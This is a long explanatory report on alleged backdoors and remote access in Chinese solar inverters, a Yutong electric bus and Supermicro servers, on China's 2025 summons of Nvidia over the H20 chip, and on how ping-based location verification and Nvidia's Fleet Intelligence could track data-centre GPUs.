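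An attacker would not need hidden radios for this, because manufacturers and their partners run online platforms that manage huge numbers of inverters through the normal, documented connection. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws in two such platforms, run by the Chinese companies Deye and Solarman, which together managed about 195 GW of solar capacity worldwide. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* puts this at a fifth of the world's solar output. Deye and Solarman fixed the flaws.

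In November 2025 a researcher named Jakkaru told the manufacturer AP Systems about a flaw that could have let an attacker shut down large numbers of its inverters at once. According to pv magazine, he estimated that breaking in would have taken about three days without AI and one hour with it. The company expected the fix to take about three months.

Nobody has shown that the companies intended these vulnerabilities. But they were at least as serious for the grid as the reported radios, because one break-in could have reached every inverter on a platform. Removing undocumented radios would not remove this risk.

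### A Yutong bus inside a mountain

In August 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a large Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Bus-News reported that the test was called "Lion Cage".

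The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could be updated only by a technician who physically connected to it. The Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card through which the manufacturer could reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the provider has since fixed them.

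An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) opened by saying that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", then quoted Ruter's more cautious wording. Ruter showed that Yutong had a connection to a system that could disable the bus, but it did not report stopping a bus that way or accuse Yutong of hiding the connection. ScandAsia described the connection as legitimate maintenance access and reported that Ruter had no evidence of misuse.

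Yutong answered that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sent updates only with the operator's approval, that these affected comfort, displays and diagnostics rather than driving, and that it kept European vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt. Its denial is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power systems. Yutong may have been describing what its updates normally do, while Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. If Yutong's own software enforces the limits, a later update could remove them. Where the data is stored has little bearing on whether someone could stop a bus remotely.

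Ruter could isolate the bus because the bus's systems were only loosely connected to one another and a single channel led from the outside to the critical functions. It could cut the bus off completely, or delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reached the vehicle. Ruter said it was putting these measures in place and would set stricter security requirements for future purchases. It also warned that buses with more driver assistance and automation would be harder to isolate, so the rules needed to be in place before those buses arrived.

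### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company with suppliers in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article called it the most significant supply-chain attack known against American companies, according to Federal Times (2018). If the story were true, it would be a clear case of a Chinese hardware backdoor.

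Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources in the companies and the US government for its claim that Chinese agents had tampered with servers, but three weeks later no one had been able to corroborate it, according to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018). Apple and Amazon issued more specific denials than companies often give in security cases. Apple said it had "never found malicious chips" in any server and knew of no FBI investigation, and Amazon said it had never found modified hardware in Supermicro boards in its systems, according to TechRadar's *Apple and Amazon deny allegations of server tampering by Chinese agents*. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*.

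In December an outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Like opening a sample of chips, the audit could not rule out a few altered boards sent to chosen customers, but Bloomberg had described altered boards in dozens of companies. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) argued that someone would have published a photograph of a chip by then if tampering had happened on that scale, and that spies had easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but again produced no chip, and no public evidence has confirmed its claims.

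The NSA's own implants in network equipment helped make the Supermicro story plausible, but they did not show that it was true. The number of sources added little support because readers could not tell how many had seen one of the boards and how many had only heard about one. The 2025 inverter report has some of the same weaknesses, but it is more credible than the Supermicro story because the Energy Department did not deny it and the highway agency later issued a similar warning. The account of the crane modem is more credible still, because the Coast Guard has described and photographed the modem under its own name.

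### An undeclared maintenance link is not always a backdoor

The spreader modem was plainly installed on purpose, but it is less clear whether anyone meant to hide it. If nobody did, it was not a backdoor. A part may be missing from a drawing because someone concealed it or because the paperwork was sloppy, and the port cannot tell which from the drawing alone. The link in the Yutong bus is less like a backdoor, because the manufacturer needs some connection to deliver over-the-air updates.

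Evidence from inside the manufacturer could often settle the question. Internal emails might show that managers ordered staff to keep a modem secret, or a service manual might explain how to use it. It would also help to know whether the company installed the same part in equipment sold within China, where it could not be meant for spying on foreign ports. American investigators have published no such evidence about ZPMC or the inverter makers.

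Intent matters much less to an operator protecting its equipment than to a government accusing a company. A modem that an engineer installed to save a trip up the crane gives the same access as one installed for an intelligence service, and it could later be used for spying without any change to the hardware. Beijing could order ZPMC to help, and a hacker who stole the maintenance password would not need the company's help. A port therefore has good reason to remove an unexplained modem at once, though the modem alone would not justify accusing ZPMC of spying.

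### Official responses up to late 2026

In February 2024 President Biden signed an order that strengthened the Coast Guard's powers over port cybersecurity, alongside a $20 billion plan for port infrastructure. That November the Coast Guard issued further requirements for Chinese-made cranes in its *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (2024). It cited "built-in vulnerabilities for remote access and control" and intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure, according to FreightWaves' *US warns of cyberthreat from China container cranes*. These reasons did not include a claim that anyone had tampered with the cranes.

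Dark Reading's *Concerns Over Supply Chain Attacks on US Seaports Grow* pointed out that disabling modems can make maintenance harder, which gave ports a reason to resist stricter rules. The Coast Guard recommends removing every modem that a crane doesn't need and challenging contracts that require remote access. It found the best security at ports that had argued with their suppliers over such clauses. MARAD's *Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026) still warns that it may be possible to control, service and program ZPMC cranes remotely.

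Replacing the cranes would take much longer. *STS 2025 order book & trends* (van der Poel, 2026) found that buyers worldwide still depended heavily on Chinese manufacturers for cranes delivered in 2025. Washington planned extra duties on Chinese cranes but suspended them in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with Beijing, and it has extended the suspension to 9 January 2027, according to *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (Schuler, 2026). Officials were therefore willing to delay one means of reducing the dependence, but they may still have been worried about modems, because the duties came from an investigation into China's dominance of shipbuilding and shipping.

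American agencies' published concerns about inverters go well beyond hidden radios. *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance White Paper* (2026), from the solar-industry standards group SunSpec Alliance, describes the agencies' fear that attackers could use poorly protected remote access to shut down many inverters at once, or send malicious code from a compromised foreign update server. Both attacks would use connections that the buyer may already know about.

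European governments have also focused on access. After Ruter published its results, authorities in Denmark and Britain began investigating their own Yutong buses. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers across critical sectors, including energy. Lithuania had already passed a narrower law in November 2024 that bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if the manufacturer can no longer reach the controls.

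## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre GPU designed for Chinese customers. The CAC cited American lawmakers who wanted to track exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said the technology was ready. It did not identify any suspicious part in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the CAC appears never to have published a conclusion.

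### A chip that Washington blocked and then released

Nvidia's H20, released in late 2023, had 15 to 30 per cent of the performance of the company's flagship H100 but provided 80 per cent of its revenue in China, according to 德正 (2025) of the German broadcaster DW. The chip moves data in and out of memory quickly, which suits it to inference, or running a trained model. Biden administration officials had estimated that inference on advanced models would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much without the H20, according to *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times.

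The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in mid-July. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that members of both parties in Congress objected to the reversal. Democratic senators wrote that the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not, and the Republican John Moolenaar warned that China would use American chips to train AI for its military.

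Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales on television on 15 July, saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to keep the country reliant on American technology, according to *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* (Kurtenbach, 2025). Senior Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting", according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Notebookcheck.

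On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, that some foreign chips might contain backdoors added during design or manufacture. It suggested that people in the most sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an analysis from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, covers both documents. American and Chinese negotiators then met in Stockholm for trade talks, and China summoned Nvidia a few days later.

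### The notice of 31 July

The CAC's short notice begins by claiming that Nvidia's chips had recently been "exposed for having serious security issues", in Geopolitechs' translation. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses the milder phrase "alleged to pose serious security risks". As grounds, the notice says that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to have "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC therefore required Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material.

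The notice does not mention any examination of an H20, or any specific component, code or suspicious network traffic. It does not report that any chip had revealed its location or stopped working. It also treats vulnerabilities and backdoors as one kind of risk, so Nvidia could not tell whether the CAC suspected a mistake or sabotage.

The notice cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its legal basis, but no specific articles. Geopolitechs identified Articles 56, 44 and 64, respectively, as the likely ones. Each lets officials summon a company when they discover significant security risks and require it to remove those risks. The articles deal with companies that run networks or process data, so they are an awkward fit for a chip seller.

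A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs put the largest fine Nvidia might face under these laws at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The greater danger was that the CAC would open a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron failed, but it did not announce one. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) noted that many summonses lead to nothing further, citing Walmart, which Chinese officials had summoned that March.

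### The American experts behind the accusation

The lawmakers were almost certainly the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require location checks in export-controlled chips. The CAC did not name the experts either. Its most likely source is Reuters' 5 May report, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025), an article in the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, also linked the CAC's concern about tracking to that story.

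In it, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, though Reuters named only one, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He said tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in. When the bill was introduced, Foster again said "we have the technical tools", in a statement from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

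The same Reuters story included qualifications that the CAC left out. Location checks were not in broad use, and Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as more complex than checking location. If this story was the CAC's source, the CAC overstated it by calling remote shutdown mature.

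The experts may also have been those behind a 2024 report that Fist co-wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, cited the report ten days after the summons in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). According to the article, the report found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel already had many of the functions that such controls would need, though some were inactive.

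A chip can have the parts needed for tracking without reporting to anyone. The bill is modest evidence that the H20 was not reporting to anyone, because lawmakers had little reason to demand a feature that Washington was already using. A suspicious official in Beijing could reply that intelligence agencies don't tell Congress everything, and might wonder what the White House meant by "existing" features. But that suspicion is still inferred from motive, which is the weakest grade of evidence, even if the Americans had stated the motive unusually openly. On the public record, China had much better grounds to worry about the chips Nvidia would sell next, and about future firmware for the ones it had already sold.

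### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips do not have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August it published a longer and broader denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese version appeared under the name of David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. His profile on the Chinese blog, NVIDIA's *David Reber Jr*, mentions more than ten years of technology and security work for the US government.

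The post argues that a kill switch in a chip would create a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. A built-in switch would bypass all of them, and anyone who stole the means of using it could shut down every chip that has one. The damage could be widespread because Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centres. The owner could not remove a switch built into the hardware.

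Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed to encrypt telephone calls and the US government announced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip transmitted a short block of data containing the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

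In 1994 the American cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way around this. The receiving chip used a 16-bit code to check that the block was genuine, so on average one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one worked, then talk using the NSA's strong encryption without investigators being able to decrypt the conversation. The government abandoned the project within a few years.

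According to Nvidia's post, Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. Blaze's discovery supports a slightly different objection, that a built-in control may not work even for the government that demanded it. Clipper also differed from the backdoor the CAC alleged, because Washington had disclosed its access publicly.

Nvidia also rejected a comparison between kill switches and the phone features that let owners locate or erase a lost phone remotely. It said those features are optional software that the user controls, whereas a hardwired kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't address what American lawmakers were proposing, which was a location check that the buyer knows about and can't refuse.

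These are good reasons for a chipmaker not to install a kill switch, but they can't show that Nvidia hadn't installed one. Crypto AG's managers could have made the same argument about the dangers of weak encryption. The post also does not discuss firmware updates, although Nvidia's power to sign them is already a single point of failure.

Nvidia evidently meant the post for Washington as well as Beijing, since it warned that kill switches would harm America's economy and security. On the day the post appeared, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, The Spokesman-Review reported. Nvidia was trying to convince China that it had built no such controls and to persuade the US government not to require them.

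### What Chinese state media alleged

On 1 August news outlets around the world reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" It demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project, which studies the country's press, found that the commentary never ran in the printed paper. Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor, had posted it on one of the paper's WeChat accounts with an accompanying video. A formal commentary in print would have signalled the leadership's view, but an informal post could put pressure on Nvidia without committing any senior official to a position.

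Some Chinese commentators treated backdoors as only a possibility. Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, discussed in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

The CCTV-affiliated account was more specific on 10 August. It described a hidden circuit in the H20's power-management section that could cut off the processor or give it an unstable voltage once the chip reached a certain temperature or running time. Another possibility was start-up firmware that checked the chip's location or licence and stopped it from running if the check failed. The article also raised suspicions about CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers use, because an update might activate a backdoor or install one that tracked the machine and copied its files.

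The article describes all of these as things Nvidia could do, and does not claim that anyone had found them in an H20. Its simplest example is a chip that shuts itself down after 500 hours of use, or about three weeks of continuous running. Chinese companies had been using H20s for well over a year by the time of the summons, so a timer of that length would have stopped the chips long before then. A timer set for several years would not have gone off yet.

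Two days later *Global Times* published further suggestions from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360. He said that a graphics driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU, is complicated enough to conceal a backdoor, that it could work out a machine's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks, and that customers could hardly inspect every update. He also said that American intelligence might tamper with a chip without its maker's cooperation. The NSA's interception of Cisco equipment shows that this fear is reasonable.

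Both articles also cited the Clipper case. The CCTV-affiliated account claimed that Washington had learned from Clipper's failure to arrange backdoors quietly instead of debating them in public. It gave no evidence, but the history of Dual_EC_DRBG fits the claim fairly well.

Much of the CCTV-affiliated article was about whether the H20 was worth buying. It said the chip was too weak to train the largest models and, at about 0.37 trillion calculations a second per watt, fell short of a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. It concluded that customers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green, advanced nor safe. Speed and electricity use have nothing to do with backdoors, so raising them suggests that the author wanted to discourage sales whether or not the chip was secure.

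### What proof Nvidia could have supplied

The state newspaper *China Daily* wrote in *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) that Nvidia "needs to prove both its chips and intentions are clean." No company could fully meet that demand for a modern processor. Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that most of the H20's design was secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed, so outsiders could not quickly check Nvidia's denial. Most other advanced processors are also hard for outsiders to check quickly, for the same reasons.

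Nvidia could have offered partial evidence by opening its firmware and driver code to Chinese inspectors, as Huawei did for the British at Banbury, though the Chinese, like the British, would have struggled to vouch for every update. It could also have provided the H20's design files for comparison with a dismantled chip, but the files would have been valuable to Chinese competitors and might have needed an American export licence. An easier concession would have been to let customers run the chips indefinitely without updates or an internet connection.

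Chinese companies could run some tests without Nvidia's help. An engineer could disconnect a server full of H20s from the internet to see whether they kept working, then reconnect it and record everything it tried to send. Finding nothing would not rule out a dormant kill switch, but a single unexplained message to an American server would have given the CAC the kind of evidence it lacked. According to Bloomberg's report in Gulf Times, Chinese officials wrote to companies that summer and asked, among other things, whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The question suggests that the government had no decisive finding of its own, although it may just have been looking for more.

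MLex (2025) reported on 8 August that an analysis in an outlet tied to the CAC had called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips. Existing reviews had therefore probably not found a backdoor.

### No published outcome

On 22 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the company had "put to rest" the question of backdoors in the H20. He said he hoped its response to the Chinese government would be "sufficient". Neither side published that response, and no CAC ruling on whether the H20 was safe has come to light. In the Micron case, by contrast, the CAC announced a verdict after seven weeks, though it did not explain it.

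By the time Huang spoke, Nvidia had asked some suppliers to stop work on the H20, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO in Taipei to visit TSMC says in talks with US*. Chinese officials had been privately discouraging companies from buying the chip, so the suspicion hurt sales without the CAC having to give evidence for it.

### Alarm, bargaining or help for Chinese chipmakers

Some of the alarm was probably real. Chen, who advises companies on Chinese policy, wrote that sources close to the CAC feared Washington might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely, and that the regulator wanted to warn American chipmakers. Officials seem less likely to have thought the H20s already in China were dangerous. Chinese state-backed bodies had openly used them for some time, according to a Bloomberg analysis excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Draws Red Lines on US Chip Tracking With Nvidia Meeting*, and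 the CAC did not publicly order anyone to disconnect them.

The summons came just after the Stockholm talks, so some observers suspected a bargaining tactic. Chen thought China was presenting itself as a buyer that could walk away, mainly for a domestic audience. Refusing the H20 gave Beijing some leverage, because Washington wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips and had arranged to take 15 per cent of the sales revenue. Accounts differed over who had wanted the sales. China's commerce ministry denied having asked Washington to lift the ban, while Huang said Chinese officials had urged him for some time to obtain the licences.

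The evidence for industrial policy is stronger, partly because some of it predates the summons. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese processors over the H20. *China Daily*'s editorial on the summons was largely about American attempts to hold back Huawei's Ascend chips, and quoted the White House adviser David Sacks on the need to deprive Huawei of its large home market. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester thought renewed H20 sales would help China's AI companies in the short term but could slow its chipmakers, according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*. Two bodies not mainly concerned with finding backdoors, the state planning agency and the industry ministry, also worked with the CAC to discourage purchases, according to the *Financial Times* report as summarized in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged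 purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

But industrial policy does not explain why the notice concentrated on tracking. The H20 had been on sale since 2023, and the main change by July 2025 was that American politicians were openly planning to put location checks in exported chips. The notice makes most sense as a warning against those plans, from a government that already wanted its companies to buy fewer American processors. In September the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Analysts quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China's US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) cautioned Washington against dismissing that order as a negotiating tactic, because China might be serious about doing without American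 chips.

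## Whether data-centre GPUs can be tracked or shut down remotely

Remote tracking and remote shutdown are separate engineering problems, although the CAC's notice to Nvidia described them as one mature technology. By late 2026 Nvidia had software that could indicate which country a GPU was in, as long as the operator installed it and kept the server online. A shutdown function that works against the owner's wishes would need more than that, and nobody has publicly shown one in a data-centre GPU that Nvidia has sold.

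### The parts that matter

An ordinary data-centre GPU has no antenna or internet connection of its own. It sits inside a server, and anything it sends out passes through the server's other components. Tracking or disabling the chip remotely therefore depends on several components, which different people control.

The identity key is a secret number that Nvidia builds into each chip of its Hopper generation (including the H100, H200 and H20) and later generations. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a particular genuine chip. The owner can't change or remove the key. It needs no network connection and does nothing until another program requests a signature from the chip.

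Small processors inside the GPU manage its start-up, power and memory, and they run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Some of this firmware is stored on the circuit board, and the driver loads the rest each time the GPU starts. Nvidia alone controls the firmware's contents, but operators choose when to install a new version. The firmware runs without a network connection, and operators of offline data centres can install updates from a disk.

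The driver, which Nvidia writes and the operator installs, runs on the server's main processor. It works offline, but on a connected server it could send data anywhere the operator's firewall allows. Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs in the Linux kernel. This helps inspectors, though the firmware and much of CUDA remain closed-source.

A server also has a management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard that lets technicians restart the machine or reinstall its firmware remotely, even when the main system is off. Technicians reach it over a network, which careful operators keep separate from the internet. The server's manufacturer normally supplies the controller's firmware and the operator holds the passwords, so Nvidia is often not involved.

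The management controller is the closest of these parts to an existing remote off switch. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software from the American company AMI that let an attacker in without a password. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that attackers were exploiting it. An intruder could have used the flaw to shut down a server full of GPUs without touching any Nvidia code.

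Remote attestation uses the identity key to check which firmware a chip is running. The chip measures the firmware it has loaded, adds a fresh random number from the verifier, and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of versions that Nvidia has approved. An operator can run the check on its own premises, but it still needs certificates and reference values from Nvidia, and an outside party needs some connection to the chip. A valid result shows that the chip runs Nvidia's firmware, but not what that firmware does.

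### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to reply. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with its identity key and returns. The server records how long the exchange took, then checks the signature to identify the chip.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If v is that speed and t is the time for the round trip, the distance d between the server and the chip must satisfy

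d ≤ v·t/2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres away. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometres from Singapore, so the declaration could be true. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

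A cautious regulator might account for the possibility of a microwave or satellite link, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. The same reply would then mean the chip was within 750 kilometres, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

Real replies are slower than these minimum times because cables seldom run straight, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A smuggler could also deliberately delay the reply. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has worked on the method, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

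A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both take 40 milliseconds to reply, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. Moving the server closer to China wouldn't solve this. A chip in Shenzhen could reply to a server in Hong Kong almost instantly, but its owner would have a strong incentive to delay or block the reply.

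Small delays matter most near borders, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from the nearest point in China, so a server there could rule out China as the chip's location only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds. A chip that took 10 milliseconds to sign would fail this test even if it were beside the server. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have worked on protocols that do the slow calculations before or after the timed exchange, so that the chip performs only a trivial step during it.

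Using several servers narrows the location further, because each reply gives a circle around one server and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using each delay to estimate the chip's actual distance from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical memo drawing on interviews with seven academics, puts the median error of such estimates below 100 kilometres, though this depends on having enough servers nearby.

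An estimated position is easier to manipulate than a limit because it relies on assumptions about how much delay is normal. Someone who slows the replies to some servers more than others can shift the estimate. These delays also enlarge the overlapping circles, but the circles still contain the chip's true location, so a regulator worried about deliberate deception should rely on them.

### Relays, stolen keys and chips that don't reply

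A smuggler might put a computer in Singapore to reply for a chip in Shenzhen. This fails as long as the signing key stays inside the chip, because the computer in Singapore can't sign the random number it receives. It has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for a reply, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. A VPN, which routes traffic through another place to disguise its origin, only makes the journey longer. The protocol must tie the timed step to the signature, or the computer in Singapore could perform the timed step quickly while the chip in Shenzhen did the signing.

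A relay that has a copy of the chip's key could reply at once and pass the test. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. Attacks on other hardware suggest this worry is reasonable. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys by tapping a server's memory wiring with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Those keys belonged to the server's main processor, not an Nvidia GPU, so the experiment doesn't show how hard a GPU's key would be to extract.

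Each GPU also has its own key, so a smuggler with a thousand chips would need to extract a thousand keys. That would be slow if each extraction took days in a laboratory, but not much of an obstacle once someone found a quick method.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key, so a smuggler could not pass the check with a copied key. In small-scale tests, their method recognised the same GPU again with up to 100 per cent accuracy. But a real system might have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart and detect owners' attempts to imitate a fingerprint, which is much harder than recognising a few chips whose owners cooperate.

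The easiest way to avoid the check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A disconnected GPU can still train a model, but it can't reply to a distant server. A missing reply could also mean that the chip has broken, is in storage or belongs to an honest company that keeps its cluster offline for security. Someone then has to visit the site or decide whether to keep supplying the customer.

Knowing a chip's correct location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would give the same result in both cases. The article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, but this objection is now weaker than the first because Nvidia's monitoring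 software covers a large number of chips.

### CSET's comparison of ways to locate chips

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the ping with its alternatives. They wanted to know which methods would help the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, to find smuggled chips. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

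The scale of the smuggling is uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and one statistical estimate suggests that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautioned that such estimates start from detected cases, so they depend heavily on whether half or nine-tenths of the smuggling remains hidden.

The CSET researchers reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. *Chip Wall*, a law-journal article by Shao (2026), divides geolocation along similar lines. Satellite positioning signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and a GPU has no receiver for them.

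CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. During a video call, for example, a dishonest operator can choose where to point the camera.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared the cost of each remaining method with the number of diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Inspectors have to travel to every site, whereas a server that already pings one chip can ping another for almost nothing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier think-tank study that helped to popularise the idea, estimated that a ping-based system would cost under $1 million, roughly the price of a few dozen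 top GPUs.

Running so many scenarios makes the ranking less likely to depend on one odd assumption, but it can't make up for not knowing how smugglers would respond. Feldgoise said it was impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter, and that pings had serious limitations. CSET therefore recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results, and thought the bureau should at first let companies use any method that met all four criteria.

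Inspectors can use pings to decide which of a thousand sites to visit, and a visit can establish whether a chip that doesn't respond is in a broken server or has left the country. The CAC couldn't have used either method to find out whether the H20 contained a backdoor, because CSET was studying how to catch dishonest owners, not the dishonest manufacturer the CAC was worried about.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

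In 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. That December, Reuters reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to the story, published in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in the preceding months, and customers would be able to install it as an optional update. The software would use the chip's confidential-computing functions, which include remote attestation, and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

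That same month, Nvidia announced the software as an opt-in service for monitoring the temperature, power use and performance of large groups of GPUs. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, Nvidia said the service only read data from the chips and contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This careful wording does not rule out software that helps to track GPUs by using signal delays to work out which country they are in.

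Nvidia released the service to all customers in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server, and the agent sends readings to a website Nvidia runs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service was free and supported the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia published the agent's source code, so a customer can see what the agent collects and block it at the firewall.

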